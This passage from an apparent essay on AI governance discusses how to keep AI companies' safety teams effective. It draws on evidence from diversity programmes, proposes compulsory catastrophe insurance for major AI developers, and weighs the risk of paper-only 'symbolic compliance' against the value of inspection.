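| Diversity in managers' reviews | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |

Committees and dedicated staff helped all three groups, while training and reviews had small and mixed effects. Training and reviews also worked better for white women in workplaces that had made somebody responsible. Kalev and colleagues' explanation is that managers with production targets will neglect a goal that everyone shares but that is nobody's main job.

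This is a good argument against one version of embedding. A company that spreads its safety staff across departments and says that safety is now everyone's responsibility recreates the conditions in which diversity goals failed. It could embed the staff and avoid this problem by giving one person the job of checking the results.

The study was observational, and a workplace that appoints a diversity manager may also be trying harder in other ways. Kalev and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each workplace with itself over time, and they got similar results when they looked only at workplaces that had adopted a given programme. The larger difficulty is applying the results to AI. A diversity manager can tell whether the work is succeeding by counting the women in management once a year, but someone responsible for preventing a catastrophe has no comparable way to tell.

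The study also separates a legal duty from its enforcement. Companies with federal contracts had to follow affirmative action rules, but signing a contract brought no direct improvement. Government compliance reviews, which about a third of the contractors faced, increased the shares of white women and Black men in management. Discrimination lawsuits helped all three groups.

The legal duty may still have helped indirectly. After diversity training, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 11% at federal contractors but fell by about 9% at other companies. Contractors usually had someone in charge of compliance, who may have made sure the training had an effect.

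### Compulsory insurance

The harm a safety team prevents usually has no price, but insurance could give it one. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. An insurer covering all of it would charge at least $100 million a year. If the safety team halved the risk and the insurer believed it, the premium could fall by $50 million. A team of 25 people costing $25 million would then pay for itself, and the finance department would have a reason to defend it.

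But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk more than make up for this. An insurer can inspect the company, charge more for careless behaviour, leave it to pay part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. Trout expects these efforts to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, because the market does too little to discourage such accidents and companies are especially prone to misjudge the risk.

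In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement for a few major AI developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would use one specialised insurer that they own jointly, which would have no competitor to undercut and would give each developer a reason to worry about the others' safety. The law would forbid a company from relying solely on an insurer that it alone owned.

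The obvious weakness is pricing, because nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%. At the lower figure, the same team would save the company only $500,000 a year. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't pay for the research. Still, an insurer with billions at stake would at least have to ask for the safety team's evidence, and a company that had closed the team would have less to provide.

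### Paperwork without influence

The usual objection to legal duties is that companies will meet them only on paper, which Deng and colleagues call "symbolic compliance". They cite legal research on the United States' ban on discrimination at work. The law was vague, so companies created procedures and human resources offices, and courts accepted these as evidence of good faith even where little had changed. Later research found something similar in privacy. Rules that require an AI company to provide "appropriate" resources or describe its governance could easily have the same result.

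The objection is partly right, as the under-resourced data protection officers show. But even a token post gives somebody a reason to ask questions. Two of Wang and colleagues' interviewees had seen gestures made for show lead to real work. Another used paperwork as a bargaining tool, offering less of it to product teams that could show they had dealt with the risks.

A written promise also gives inspectors something to check. Results from American workplaces suggest that the law has most effect when compliance is checked, since compliance reviews achieved what the duty alone did not. Regulators could also ask for more useful documents. Deng and colleagues want companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A company can fill in a template without listening to its safety team, but it would find it harder to explain in writing why it rejected the team's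 request for two more weeks.

Inspection is much better at getting a company to follow its safety policies than at ensuring that those policies work in practice. An official or an internal auditor can check whether the company followed its testing procedure. But whether the tests would have detected a dangerous model is a scientific question, and the people best able to answer it often work on the company's own safety team.
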